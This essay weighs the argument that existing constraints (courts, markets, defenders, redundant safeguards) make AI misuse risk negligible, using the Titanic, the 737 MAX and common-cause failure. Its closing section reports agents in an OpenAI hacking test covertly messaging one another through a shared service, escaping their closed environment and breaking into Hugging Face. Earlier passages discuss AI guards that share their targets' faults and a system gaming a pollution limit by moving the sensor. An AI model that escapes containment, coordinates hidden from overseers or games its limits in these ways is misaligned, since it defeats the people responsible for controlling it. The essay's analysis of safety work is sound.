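The argument from existing constraints depends on protections that are already in place, but much of what Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a proposal. Anyone who cites them as a reason to ignore AI misuse is treating those proposals as if they were already in force. Their work better supports shifting some money and attention from AI models to hospitals, laboratories and power grids.

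### Courts and markets

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* makes a short case for relying on existing laws and courts. The centre argues that courts and agencies dealt with biotechnology and the internet by applying the law they already had on contracts, consumer protection, competition and torts (wrongs for which a victim can sue), and that they can do the same with AI. A property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers by race, a criminal who uses ChatGPT for fraud and someone who ruins a reputation with a fake video should all face legal consequences, because legal liability depends on the act and the harm rather than the tool. The centre adds that heavy new rules would slow useful work, including work on tools against misuse, and would protect established companies from new competitors.

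This is persuasive for the cases the centre mentions, because each has an offender whom a court can identify and a harm that the offender could at least partly compensate for. The centre concedes that bad actors will always find ways to misuse tools, so its claim is mainly that the law can punish misuse afterwards. The threat of punishment deters people who expect to face it, but it is less effective against a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, and courts have no obvious way to punish a misaligned AI system.

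Reputation is supposed to restrain companies before the courts do, because a company with a dangerous product loses customers. Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively, had a worse safety record and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. They believe safety helped cause these results, but the market did not act alone, since a large part of Cruise's trouble was the loss of its licence.

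Social media companies, by contrast, arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what people see, and competition from TikTok pushed them to rely on those algorithms more. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference largely to how easily people can trace a harm to its cause. Everyone can see whose car hit a pedestrian, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so no single company's reputation suffers much. American mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies also once competed by cutting corners on safety, and they stopped when regulation made them bear the costs.

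The harms of AI misuse resemble those of social media more than those of self-driving cars. If a thief uses an AI-written email to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner will probably never learn which model wrote it. She may not be a customer of the company that made the model, in which case she can't respond by switching to a competitor.

Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion releases an AI system that causes $1 trillion of harm. Even if courts take everything the firm owns, the victims will recover only 1% of their losses. The victims or taxpayers will bear the rest.

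The same limit weakens the firm's reason to be careful beforehand. Suppose the chance of the disaster is one in 100, and a safety measure costing $200 million would halve it. The measure reduces the expected harm by $5 billion, so it is worth 25 times its price to society. But the firm's owners can lose at most $10 billion, so the measure reduces their expected loss by only $50 million, and they are $150 million better off without it. The managers might still pay for it out of conscience, but the threat of being sued would not be enough to make them.

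Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. They write that if a company is big enough, it is "little consolation" that carelessness will eventually put it out of business, because it might take civilisation down with it. They prefer a less concentrated industry, which would limit how much damage any one company could do, but a smaller company also has less money to compensate its victims. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat. If the $10 billion firm had to carry $90 billion of cover, its victims would recover 10% instead of 1%, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the firm's safety work.

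A victim also has to show that the company is legally responsible. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that courts usually hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. A company that builds a program to screen job applicants can foresee unfair rejections, but one that builds a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. Courts have been reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose tools liable. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes planned over the phone.

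Often one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into an application. Product law can handle a long chain of suppliers as long as somebody pays in the end. But adaptation changes the model, so a court may have to work out whose changes led to the harm. Wang and colleagues expect this to make cases longer and more expensive, but they do not think it excuses the original developers, who still control what they release.

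### Laws that depend on practical obstacles

Laws often work partly because the offences they ban are hard to commit. A swindler who writes 20 personal letters a day reaches 5,000 people in a working year of 250 days, and a small fraud squad may be able to keep up with him. If a program can write and send 5,000 such letters in an hour, the squad can no longer cope, even though the law against fraud has not changed.

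Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should look throughout existing law for this kind of dependence on obstacles. An obstacle may be physical, such as access to a laboratory, or economic, such as the price of materials, or it may be a lack of knowledge. General-purpose AI can weaken these obstacles by combining several steps into one, finding ways around a controlled material, or cutting the time and cost of the work. Regulators who rely on an obstacle need to know whether AI is removing it.

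Wang and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think the physical obstacles to making these weapons will probably remain even if AI spreads the knowledge. Controls on laboratories and dangerous materials should therefore hold up better than the practice of leaving sensitive methods out of scientific papers. Wang and colleagues cover one field and do not count how many laws depend on obstacles that AI could remove. Their argument still undermines the common assumption that a law with a good record will keep working, because that record may be largely due to an obstacle that AI has since removed.

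### What experts expect if nothing more is done

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tries to quantify the risk that remains under existing practices. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, see one another's figures and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

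The experts estimated each risk under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further protection against AI risks. In the other, they also make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21% in the first scenario and 12% in the second.

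The 21% corresponds closely to the residual risk, *p*(1 − *e*), and the fall to 12% corresponds to the value of more effort. On these figures, the residual risk is large, and affordable measures would remove more than two-fifths of it. The figures contradict the claims that the risk is low and that more effort would add little.

The figures may well be too high, because the experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who study a danger for a living may overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records do. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low, since a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The comparison between scenarios may be more reliable than either figure, because the same people made both estimates. Even so, mentioning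 extra effort in a question encourages lower estimates, and the experts may have had different measures in mind.

The survey is also relevant to liability. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but they gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing them. Saeri and colleagues observe that a developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the full competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The $10 billion firm in the example above has the same problem. The experts assigned some of the responsibility to governments, which suggests that they do not expect competition to solve it.

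### Stronger defenders

A sufficiently capable AI system might be able to stop an attack in progress, which courts and customers cannot do. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made this claim in October 2019 during an online argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which The Next Web covered in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). According to the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that a second machine built only to neutralise a dangerous one would "win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such machines to a police force with authority over AI systems but not over people.

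LeCun meant this police force as a last resort. He expected designers to build safeguards into a powerful system from the start, as car makers fit brakes. He also thought AI systems would be easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's aims directly, while laws can only give people reasons to behave.

It is doubtful that specialised machines always beat general ones. In AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have tended to overtake methods that rely on human expertise about a particular task. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this pattern for research, though not for products. The pattern is a reason not to assume that a specialised guard would beat a general system, though it does not show that the general system would win.

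A more serious difficulty is that the defender is also an AI system. Yoshua Bengio, who also took part in the debate, understood Russell to be saying that defensive machines would be armed and could have the wrong aims too. LeCun replied that if people can build a system clever enough to escape their control, they can build an equally clever one to control it. He compared the controlling system to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces, say, fake photographs and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

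Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers train the image-making program against a discriminator that has stopped learning, the program settles on a narrow range of images that fool it. An AI guard could fail similarly if the system it watches learns to produce whatever the guard accepts. The guard and the system may also share weaknesses, particularly if the same company trained both. Bengio did not think these problems were hopeless, but he wanted more research on them.

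LeCun and Russell also drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped designing its feed to get as many clicks as possible, and he took this as a sign that people correct a machine's aims when problems appear. Russell replied that Facebook had given the wrong aim to a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only a very stupid designer would do. Both descriptions are accurate, but Facebook corrected the aim only after the system was in use, which would be too late for a failure that people could not recover from.

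In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, applied similar reasoning to human bad actors. Meta was releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and critics worried that criminals would use them. According to TIME, Zuckerberg answered that if everyone has similar generations of models, "governments and institutions with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors". Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that not all large actors are benevolent. He expected authoritarian states to use the same models to strengthen their power.

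Zuckerberg has qualified the argument. In 2024 he said on a podcast that a significant change in AI capabilities might make open release unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). When Meta returned to open releases in August 2026 with a model called Muse Glimmer, he said that an independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. He also maintained that wide access lets developers repair defences faster, according to ICTbusiness.

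In 2024 he treated the greater resources of large institutions as the protection against bad actors, but in his 2026 essay he warned that if rival laboratories lead, power will shift from individuals to larger institutions, as Fortune (2026) reported. These positions are compatible if institutions should be strong enough to stop criminals but not strong enough to dominate everyone else. It is hard to see how anyone could keep institutions' power within those limits, though, and Chaudhry's objection applies to whoever ends up with the most power.

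A defender's greater resources are enough only if defence is not too expensive. If a defender has *R* times the attacker's resources, and protecting against an attack costs *k* times as much as the attack itself, the defender can afford full protection only if *R* is at least as large as *k*. For example, a government might have 100 times the resources of a criminal gang. If the gang can choose any of 2,000 hospitals, and securing each one costs half as much as an attack, then *k* is 1,000 and the government cannot afford to secure them all.

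LeCun himself gave an example of a weak attacker beating a strong defender when he remarked that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He meant to show that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable, but by the same reasoning, a small group with an engineered virus might do great harm to a state with far more computing power.

In computer security *k* can be low, because a software company can write one repair and send it to millions of machines. With vaccines, someone has to make and deliver a dose for each person. This is a reason to be cautious about applying Narayanan and Kapoor's history of worms and fuzzers to biology. They themselves recommend measuring the balance separately in each field.

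Defenders also have to stay ahead, and their lead is short. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. Some companies try to use that time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they can find and fix flaws in their software, and OpenAI has a grant programme for cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan consider both efforts important but insufficient.

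How much a head start of a few months helps defenders depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose a company gets early access to a new model in January, uses it to find a flaw in its own software, and releases a repair in February. In May, criminals get an open-weight model that can find the same flaw, though the defenders still have a better one. A bank that installed the repair in February is protected against attacks on that flaw, but a hospital that updates its systems only in January and July is exposed for two months.

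Misalignment removes even this short lead. A criminal with an open-weight model is usually a few months behind the best defenders, but a misaligned system could be the newest and most capable one in existence. Its developer could use another copy of the same model to monitor it, but the copy might have the same wrong aims. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an alternative, in which simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. The developer would have better reason to trust such an overseer, but it would be less capable than the system it oversaw.

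## The view that existing constraints do not justify ignoring a danger

People who reject the argument from existing constraints can agree that mail filters, courts and well-equipped defenders prevent a great deal of harm, but they deny that this justifies ignoring the remaining risk. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers a range of people who see no need to worry about advanced AI. He tells most of them that, with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks the arguments he has heard often fall far short of that.

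In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, and they count this as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. But they think this history shows only that institutions can improve, not that the safeguards on a particular AI system will be adequate. If a bank's security team doubles the number of alerts it can check from 100 to 200 a day while the alerts rise from 80 to 400, the team has adapted but goes from checking every alert to missing half of them.

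### The *Titanic*'s lifeboats

The *Titanic* complied with the law on lifeboats. In 1894 the Board of Trade, the British department responsible for merchant shipping, issued a table that set the minimum number of boats by a ship's tonnage. After the sinking in 1912, the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry explained in *Board of Trade's Administration* that the table stopped at "10,000 and upwards". Every ship above that size needed 16 boats under davits, the cranes that lower them. With an extra rule for emigrant ships, the law required the *Titanic* to have lifeboat places for 962 people. It had places for 1,178 and was carrying 2,201 people.

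When the Board drew up the table, the largest emigrant steamer afloat was the *Lucania*, at 12,952 tons. The same table still applied to the *Titanic*, which was 46,328 tons.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had left the lifeboat requirement alone. His explanation is a nearly complete argument from existing constraints. He said that the Atlantic trade had a clean record, that newer ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments, and that the companies had agreed on routes that reduced the danger from ice, fog and collisions. He added that wireless had become common on the passenger ships and that owners were already carrying more boats than the law required. He also doubted that a crew could launch more boats quickly.

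A committee of the Board's officers had looked at the same trade in 1886. It also noted the trade's "remarkable immunity from loss of life", but recommended doubling the required boats and persuading owners to carry enough boats and rafts for everyone.

Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in Chalmers's explanation but did not think it justified the delay. A provision made in 1894 for ships of 10,000 tons could not still be sufficient when shipyards were building ships of 45,000. He also drew the opposite lesson from the owners who exceeded the rules, since they had evidently recognised that the rules were not enough.

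Chalmers relied on some protections that his department had little control over. In *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels*, the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry said that the *Titanic*'s bulkheads were better than an 1894 committee had asked for, but that further subdivision would probably have kept the ship afloat longer. The Board apparently had no power to require it.

More boats would not necessarily have saved everyone. Only about 700 people survived, so hundreds of places in the boats went unused, which partly supports Chalmers's worry about launching them. Still, the rule was in force, the owners did more than it required, and it no longer suited the ships it covered.

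### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed after six minutes, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

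The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of a House committee concluded that this conflict of interest and Boeing's influence had compromised the FAA's oversight (Plane & Pilot, *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*). They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020).

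Part of the failure involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Good Morning America quotes the investigators as writing that Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and additional pilot training. The FAA's head said the certification system was not broken, but acknowledged that it could improve.

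A passenger in 2017 could have truthfully said that a specialist regulator had approved the aircraft, but she would not have known how much of the checking Boeing had done itself. Bengio mentions the FAA as a regulator with enough freedom to adapt to new risks. That may be true of its wider record, but this freedom did not ensure that FAA managers listened to their engineers.

Bengio expects advanced AI to be much better than any company at finding ways around a rule. Developers cannot write down everything that would be unacceptable, so they give a system a main goal and an approximate description of what it must not do. If the system can't easily reach the goal while satisfying every interpretation of those limits, it is likely to find a solution that respects the wording but defeats the purpose. For example, if a factory owner tells an AI system to raise output while keeping measured pollution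 below a limit, the system might move the sensor.

Some constraints may not apply to an AI system. Bengio thinks armies seldom use biological weapons mainly because a disease can spread back to the side that released it. An AI system that wanted to eliminate humanity would not have that reason to hold back.

### Why a visible problem can remain unfixed

The Board of Trade eventually took up the lifeboat problem. A member of Parliament raised it in November 1910, and by early March 1911 four of the Board's officers had each proposed a larger scale of lifeboat requirements. One of these scales would have provided lifeboat places for everyone aboard the *Titanic* when it sank, although the officer who proposed it would also have allowed ships with good watertight compartments to carry fewer boats. An advisory committee reported that July. After the sinking, a speaker in Parliament complained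 that the committee had recommended 24 boats under davits for ships of 45,000 tons and that the Board had done nothing about it (Hansard, 1912). In early 1912, it was correct to say that experts were already dealing with the matter.

The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a general explanation for such delays in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when an individual can expect to know or do better than the status quo. He starts with the stock market, where anyone who notices an obviously underpriced share can make money by buying it, so the mistake soon disappears. Nobody gets a similar reward for fixing most public problems. The people who decide may gain nothing from a solution, or they may be unable to tell which of many warnings to trust. Sometimes everyone would be better off under a new arrangement, but nobody can switch to it alone.

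Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simplified model of research, in which a project needs both a scientist and a funder. Scientists want citations and funders want prestige, so a project that would save many lives but bring neither doesn't happen. One scientist who cares only about saving lives cannot fix this, because she still needs a funder who feels the same. If one scientist in 100 and one funder in 100 put lives first, a random pairing has a one in 10,000 chance of matching two such people.

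The evidential reading of the argument treats other people's inaction as a sign that a danger is not real, but inaction is much weaker evidence when the people who could act would be worse off for doing so. Inaction is informative about a share price because people can profit by trading if the price is wrong.

The same explanation is easy to overuse, because someone with enough imagination can find a bad incentive behind any inaction. Yudkowsky anticipates this in the book's chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, where he worries that some readers will spot one such flaw and conclude that they can do better themselves.

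One of Yudkowsky's own main examples also appears to be wrong. He wrote that Japan's economy had been shrinking until its central bank began printing much more money in 2013, and that growth of 2.3% followed. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that the economy had not been shrinking before then, apart from the fall during the Great Recession, and that the trend did not clearly change after 2013. This correction weakens Yudkowsky's evidence that an outsider can often judge better than the experts, but leaves his explanation of why known problems persist largely intact. Anyone who uses that explanation needs evidence of the particular obstacle, such as Chalmers's testimony about the lifeboats.

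### A small yearly risk over 30 years

Even safeguards that work well can leave too much risk. Suppose they cut the yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. Over 30 years, the total risk would fall from about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰) to about 3% (1 − 0.999³⁰).

That is a large gain, but if the catastrophe is human extinction, a 3% chance still means 240 million expected deaths. To bring the 30-year risk down to one in 1,000, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 30,000, so the safeguards would have to remove about 99.7% of the original danger instead of 90%.

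A 3% risk over 30 years is tolerable when people can recover from the loss. A shopkeeper who faces that chance of a fire can buy insurance, and other shops' premiums will pay for rebuilding if the shop burns. Insurance can't make up for a loss that nobody survives. Bengio says that outcomes like extinction need special attention, if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year. If it started at 0.1% and halved each year, the total over 30 years would be about 0.2%. Someone who expects protection to improve, as Shah and Barnett do, can therefore accept the arithmetic and still be fairly optimistic. But if AI capabilities improve faster than the safeguards, the yearly risk will rise, and the total will be more than 3%.

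The figure also has to refer to a permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "existential" for extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They insist that evidence for a severe disaster is not evidence for any of these, because people may survive it and rebuild. A critic who thinks there is a 0.1% yearly chance that AI will cause a terrible war cannot simply use that number as the chance of extinction.

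### Failures that leave no chance to learn

Much of the progress in safety has come from correcting failures. Within five months of the *Titanic* disaster, the Board of Trade had drafted rules that required a lifeboat place for everyone on board. The response to the 737 MAX crashes was less encouraging. Regulators had a warning from the first crash, but they grounded the plane worldwide only after the second, which killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

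If a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise the rules. Bengio has a similar worry about laws, which governments keep amending as companies find loopholes. He doubts that governments would get many attempts against an AI system smarter than the best legal team.

Barnett, like Shah, expects gradual progress to let developers correct one system's failures in the next. He points to Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, whose hostile messages to users became a well-known embarrassment. In his view, developers made sure later models did not have the same problems.

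Barnett's answer works for failures that people can see and survive. But even a gradual change can be hard to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could slowly hand over important decisions until they could no longer realistically take them back.

Suppose a government lets AI systems decide welfare claims and then dismisses the officials who used to do it. The systems work well, so it does the same with tax, policing and the courts. Years later it wants to reverse course, but few people remember how to do the work, and the AI systems also advise the ministers who would have to approve the change. There has been no obvious failure for the government to learn from. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over decisions does not by itself lead to this result, because people may keep the power to change the arrangement. They offer it as a possibility to investigate, not a prediction.

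### The many cases in which safeguards held

Safeguards can look bad if the only examples are disasters. According to Hansard, the MP who spoke for the shipowners told the House of Commons in October 1912 that average yearly deaths in the British merchant fleet had fallen from 2,000 to 700 over 20 years, although the number of voyages had greatly increased. He added that the old rules had provided boat or raft places for everyone on 90% of the fleet's foreign-going passenger and emigrant ships.

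These figures are a fair answer to anyone who infers from the *Titanic* and the 737 MAX that safeguards usually fail. Like Schubert, the critics offer examples rather than a representative sample. Their examples show only that a danger can be serious even when there are rules in force and experts responsible for them. But that is enough to defeat the argument that a danger can be ignored simply because safeguards exist.

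The shipowners' figures also don't show where the danger was. The ships without enough lifeboat places included the largest, which carried the most people. About 1,500 people died on the *Titanic*, more than twice the yearly average that the MP gave for the whole merchant fleet. An average over ordinary years was a poor guide to the risk of a loss that large.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

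Another objection is that concern about huge losses would justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger says that he will destroy the world unless you give him £10. If you think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is eight lives. Few people would pay him, and anyone who did could expect others to make the same threat.

Bengio describes this objection as a comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because they risk an infinite loss if they are wrong. He answers that the probabilities of harm from AI are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction-level harm at 5%. He adds that concern about AI does not depend on an infinite loss, since many finite harms would also be unacceptable.

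This answer works if the 5% estimate is even roughly right. Bengio treats it as a collection of informed intuitions, useful as a signal but not enough to determine policy alone. It could easily be too high, but even if it were 50 times too high, the true figure would be 0.1%, a million times the chance that the stranger is telling the truth. The objection would be much stronger against someone who had no evidence for the danger and relied only on the size of the loss.

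If a million people working on AI safety would together reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each person's average share would be one in 100 million. That share corresponds to 80 expected lives, even though the probability looks small enough for a sensible person to ignore. Each share is small because many people are contributing to a substantial result, as when a town builds a flood wall. The comparison with the stranger would be fair if there were no good reason to think that the million people would change anything.

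### The cost of overreacting

Precautions can do harm too. The shipowners' MP argued that the Board's new rules would make some ships unstable by putting too many heavy lifeboats on their top decks, and make others unprofitable by requiring too much extra ballast. He thought it much safer for governments to regulate too little than too much, and blamed undue regulation for putting Britain's electrical industry years behind its foreign rivals. He was speaking for an industry that would bear the costs, but that did not make his concern about stability wrong.

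Excessive caution about AI may do harm mainly by preventing or delaying benefits such as new medicines. Bengio accepts that AI could bring enormous benefits, but he would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's life to get it sooner. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and how much it reduces the risk. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent five million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to five million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, it would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,600.

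The objection is therefore a good argument against particular precautions and against the assumption that more caution is always safer. It is a much weaker argument against paying attention to the danger, because somebody has to study a precaution to find out whether it does more harm than good. By October 1912 most shipowners had accepted that a ship should have boat or raft places for everyone on board. They were arguing with the Board about which kinds of boat to allow and where to put them, which both sides could have done years earlier.

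## Whether several safeguards fail together

People who rely on existing constraints usually have several in mind. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a phishing email succeeds only if it gets past a mail filter, a browser, an operating system and a trained employee. Even mediocre safeguards look strong together when someone multiplies their failure rates.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes a calculation by Jonathan Bendor, who wrote about redundancy in government. He imagines a car with several braking circuits, each able to stop the car and each failing one time in ten. Two circuits both fail one time in 100 (1/10 × 1/10), and three all fail one time in 1,000, which makes three circuits 100 times as reliable as one.

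Bendor says that the circuits work independently, so a fault in one doesn't affect the others. The multiplication is valid only if that is true.

### The effect of a shared cause

Suppose that all three circuits draw brake fluid from the same tank. Each circuit still fails one time in ten, but half of those failures happen because the tank has leaked. The tank is therefore empty 5% of the time, and then no circuit works. The other 95% of the time, each circuit has its own chance *q* of failing. For each circuit's total to come to 10%, 0.05 + 0.95*q* must equal 0.10, so *q* is about 0.0526. The chance that all three fail is then

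0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501

or about one in 20. That is 50 times the chance for independent circuits, although no single circuit has become less reliable. Nearly all of it comes from the tank.

| Number of circuits | Chance that all fail if they are independent | Chance that all fail if they share the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

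Adding a fourth circuit cuts the risk tenfold if it is independent, but hardly at all if it shares the same tank. Even if the tank caused only one in 100 of each circuit's failures, all three circuits would fail together about twice as often as independent ones would.

Once one circuit has failed, the chance that a second fails too is 10% when the two are independent and 53% when they are on the same tank. Testing the circuits one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each fails 10% of the time in either case.

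In the formula *p*(1 − *e*), three independent safeguards make *e* 99.9%, while three that share a cause in this way make it only 95%. For a danger with a 10% chance of happening without constraints, the residual risk is 0.01% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. Someone who assumes that the safeguards are independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

### Swiss cheese, engines and guards

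The psychologist James Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. Another slice helps if its holes are in different places from the others. Reason thought the independence of the defences mattered far more than their number.

When several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems for its controls, each with its own pumps and fluid, but shrapnel cut all three. The designer Don Norman uses the DC-10 as his classic example. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, writes that an extra safeguard helps only if it is truly independent of the existing ones, and that it seldom is. He also mentions a pilot who refused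 to believe that he was losing three engines at once because he put the odds at one in a million. Those would be the odds if the failures were independent and each had a chance of one in 100, but a shared fault can make losing all three far more likely.

Several safeguards can fail together because of an ordinary mistake. In the 1970s, engineers reviewed common-cause failures in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works, and attributed most of them to design and maintenance errors. For example, a mechanic who misunderstands how to fit a part may well fit it wrongly in the main system and in every backup.

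Adding a safeguard can also create a new way for all the safeguards to fail together. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave the example of a spare jet engine, which can keep a plane flying when the other engines stop but can also explode or catch fire and destroy them. For illustration, he assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines.

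Suppose that each engine fails once in 1,000 flights, and that a plane can fly on any one engine. In 10,000 flights, a plane with one engine would then crash 10 times, and a plane with two would crash 8 times. A plane with three would crash 12 times, because the third engine adds more danger than protection. Sagan says that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

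A traitor among the guards could make them all fail together. If each guard has a 1% chance of secretly working for the attackers, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including a traitor, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance. Sagan adds that people become less careful when they know others are also on guard.

Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) replied that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. A traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but should hardly matter when there are 20 guards. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, as the guards of nuclear weapons do. Bunn noted that nobody had published data on how strong Sagan's effects are, and suggested using mock attacks to collect some. A later simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008),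 supported Sagan on shared faults, but its results depend on its assumptions and can't replace the missing data.

Bunn also explains that security is harder than protection against accidents because designers have to stop intelligent people who may think of an attack that the designers did not. In the car example, the tank leaked 5% of the time by chance, but a saboteur who found out about the tank would drain it.

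The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 shows that a backup can mislead people when it shares a weakness with the part it backs up. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer worried that cold weather would affect the first ring. In Sagan's account, four senior managers there had supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold weakened both rings, and both failed.

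### What makes safeguards independent

Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they differ in their methods, information, owners and incentives. Two filters trained on the same examples of dangerous requests will probably miss the same new dangerous request, while a laboratory supplier that checks its customers' identities might still stop the person who sent it. If one team runs both a lock and an alarm, one wrong setting can disable both. An inspector who sees only the documents a company hands over will tend to miss whatever the company missed, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing's description of MCAS. If a manager and an inspector both lose money when a launch is late, both have a reason to overlook a problem.

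Outside auditors could provide some of this independence in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors currently provide too little of it. Developers usually grant access to confidential information through private contracts and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want to find ways to pay auditors that make them depend less on the companies they audit. They grade audits on four levels, with auditors relying more on what the company says at the lower levels. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

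### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, could hack, and they went looking for the answers to the test. The most detailed account is OpenAI's own technical report.

OpenAI normally puts several safeguards around the models in its products: filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions. For the agents in the test, OpenAI removed all of these at once, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on security monitoring and a closed computing environment with no direct internet access.

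The closed environment relied on an internal service to supply agents with software, and many test runs used the same login for it. Agents in separate runs discovered that they could leave messages for one another there, and they later found flaws that let them reach the internet through it. This was a common-cause failure, because the barrier between the agents and the seemingly separate barrier around them both failed through the same service.

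OpenAI had several warnings. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, and around then an internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The managers handling the response still did not know how significant the messages were.

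OpenAI rebuilt the service and fixed the flaws it knew about, but both barriers still depended on that service. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had again reached the internet through the service.

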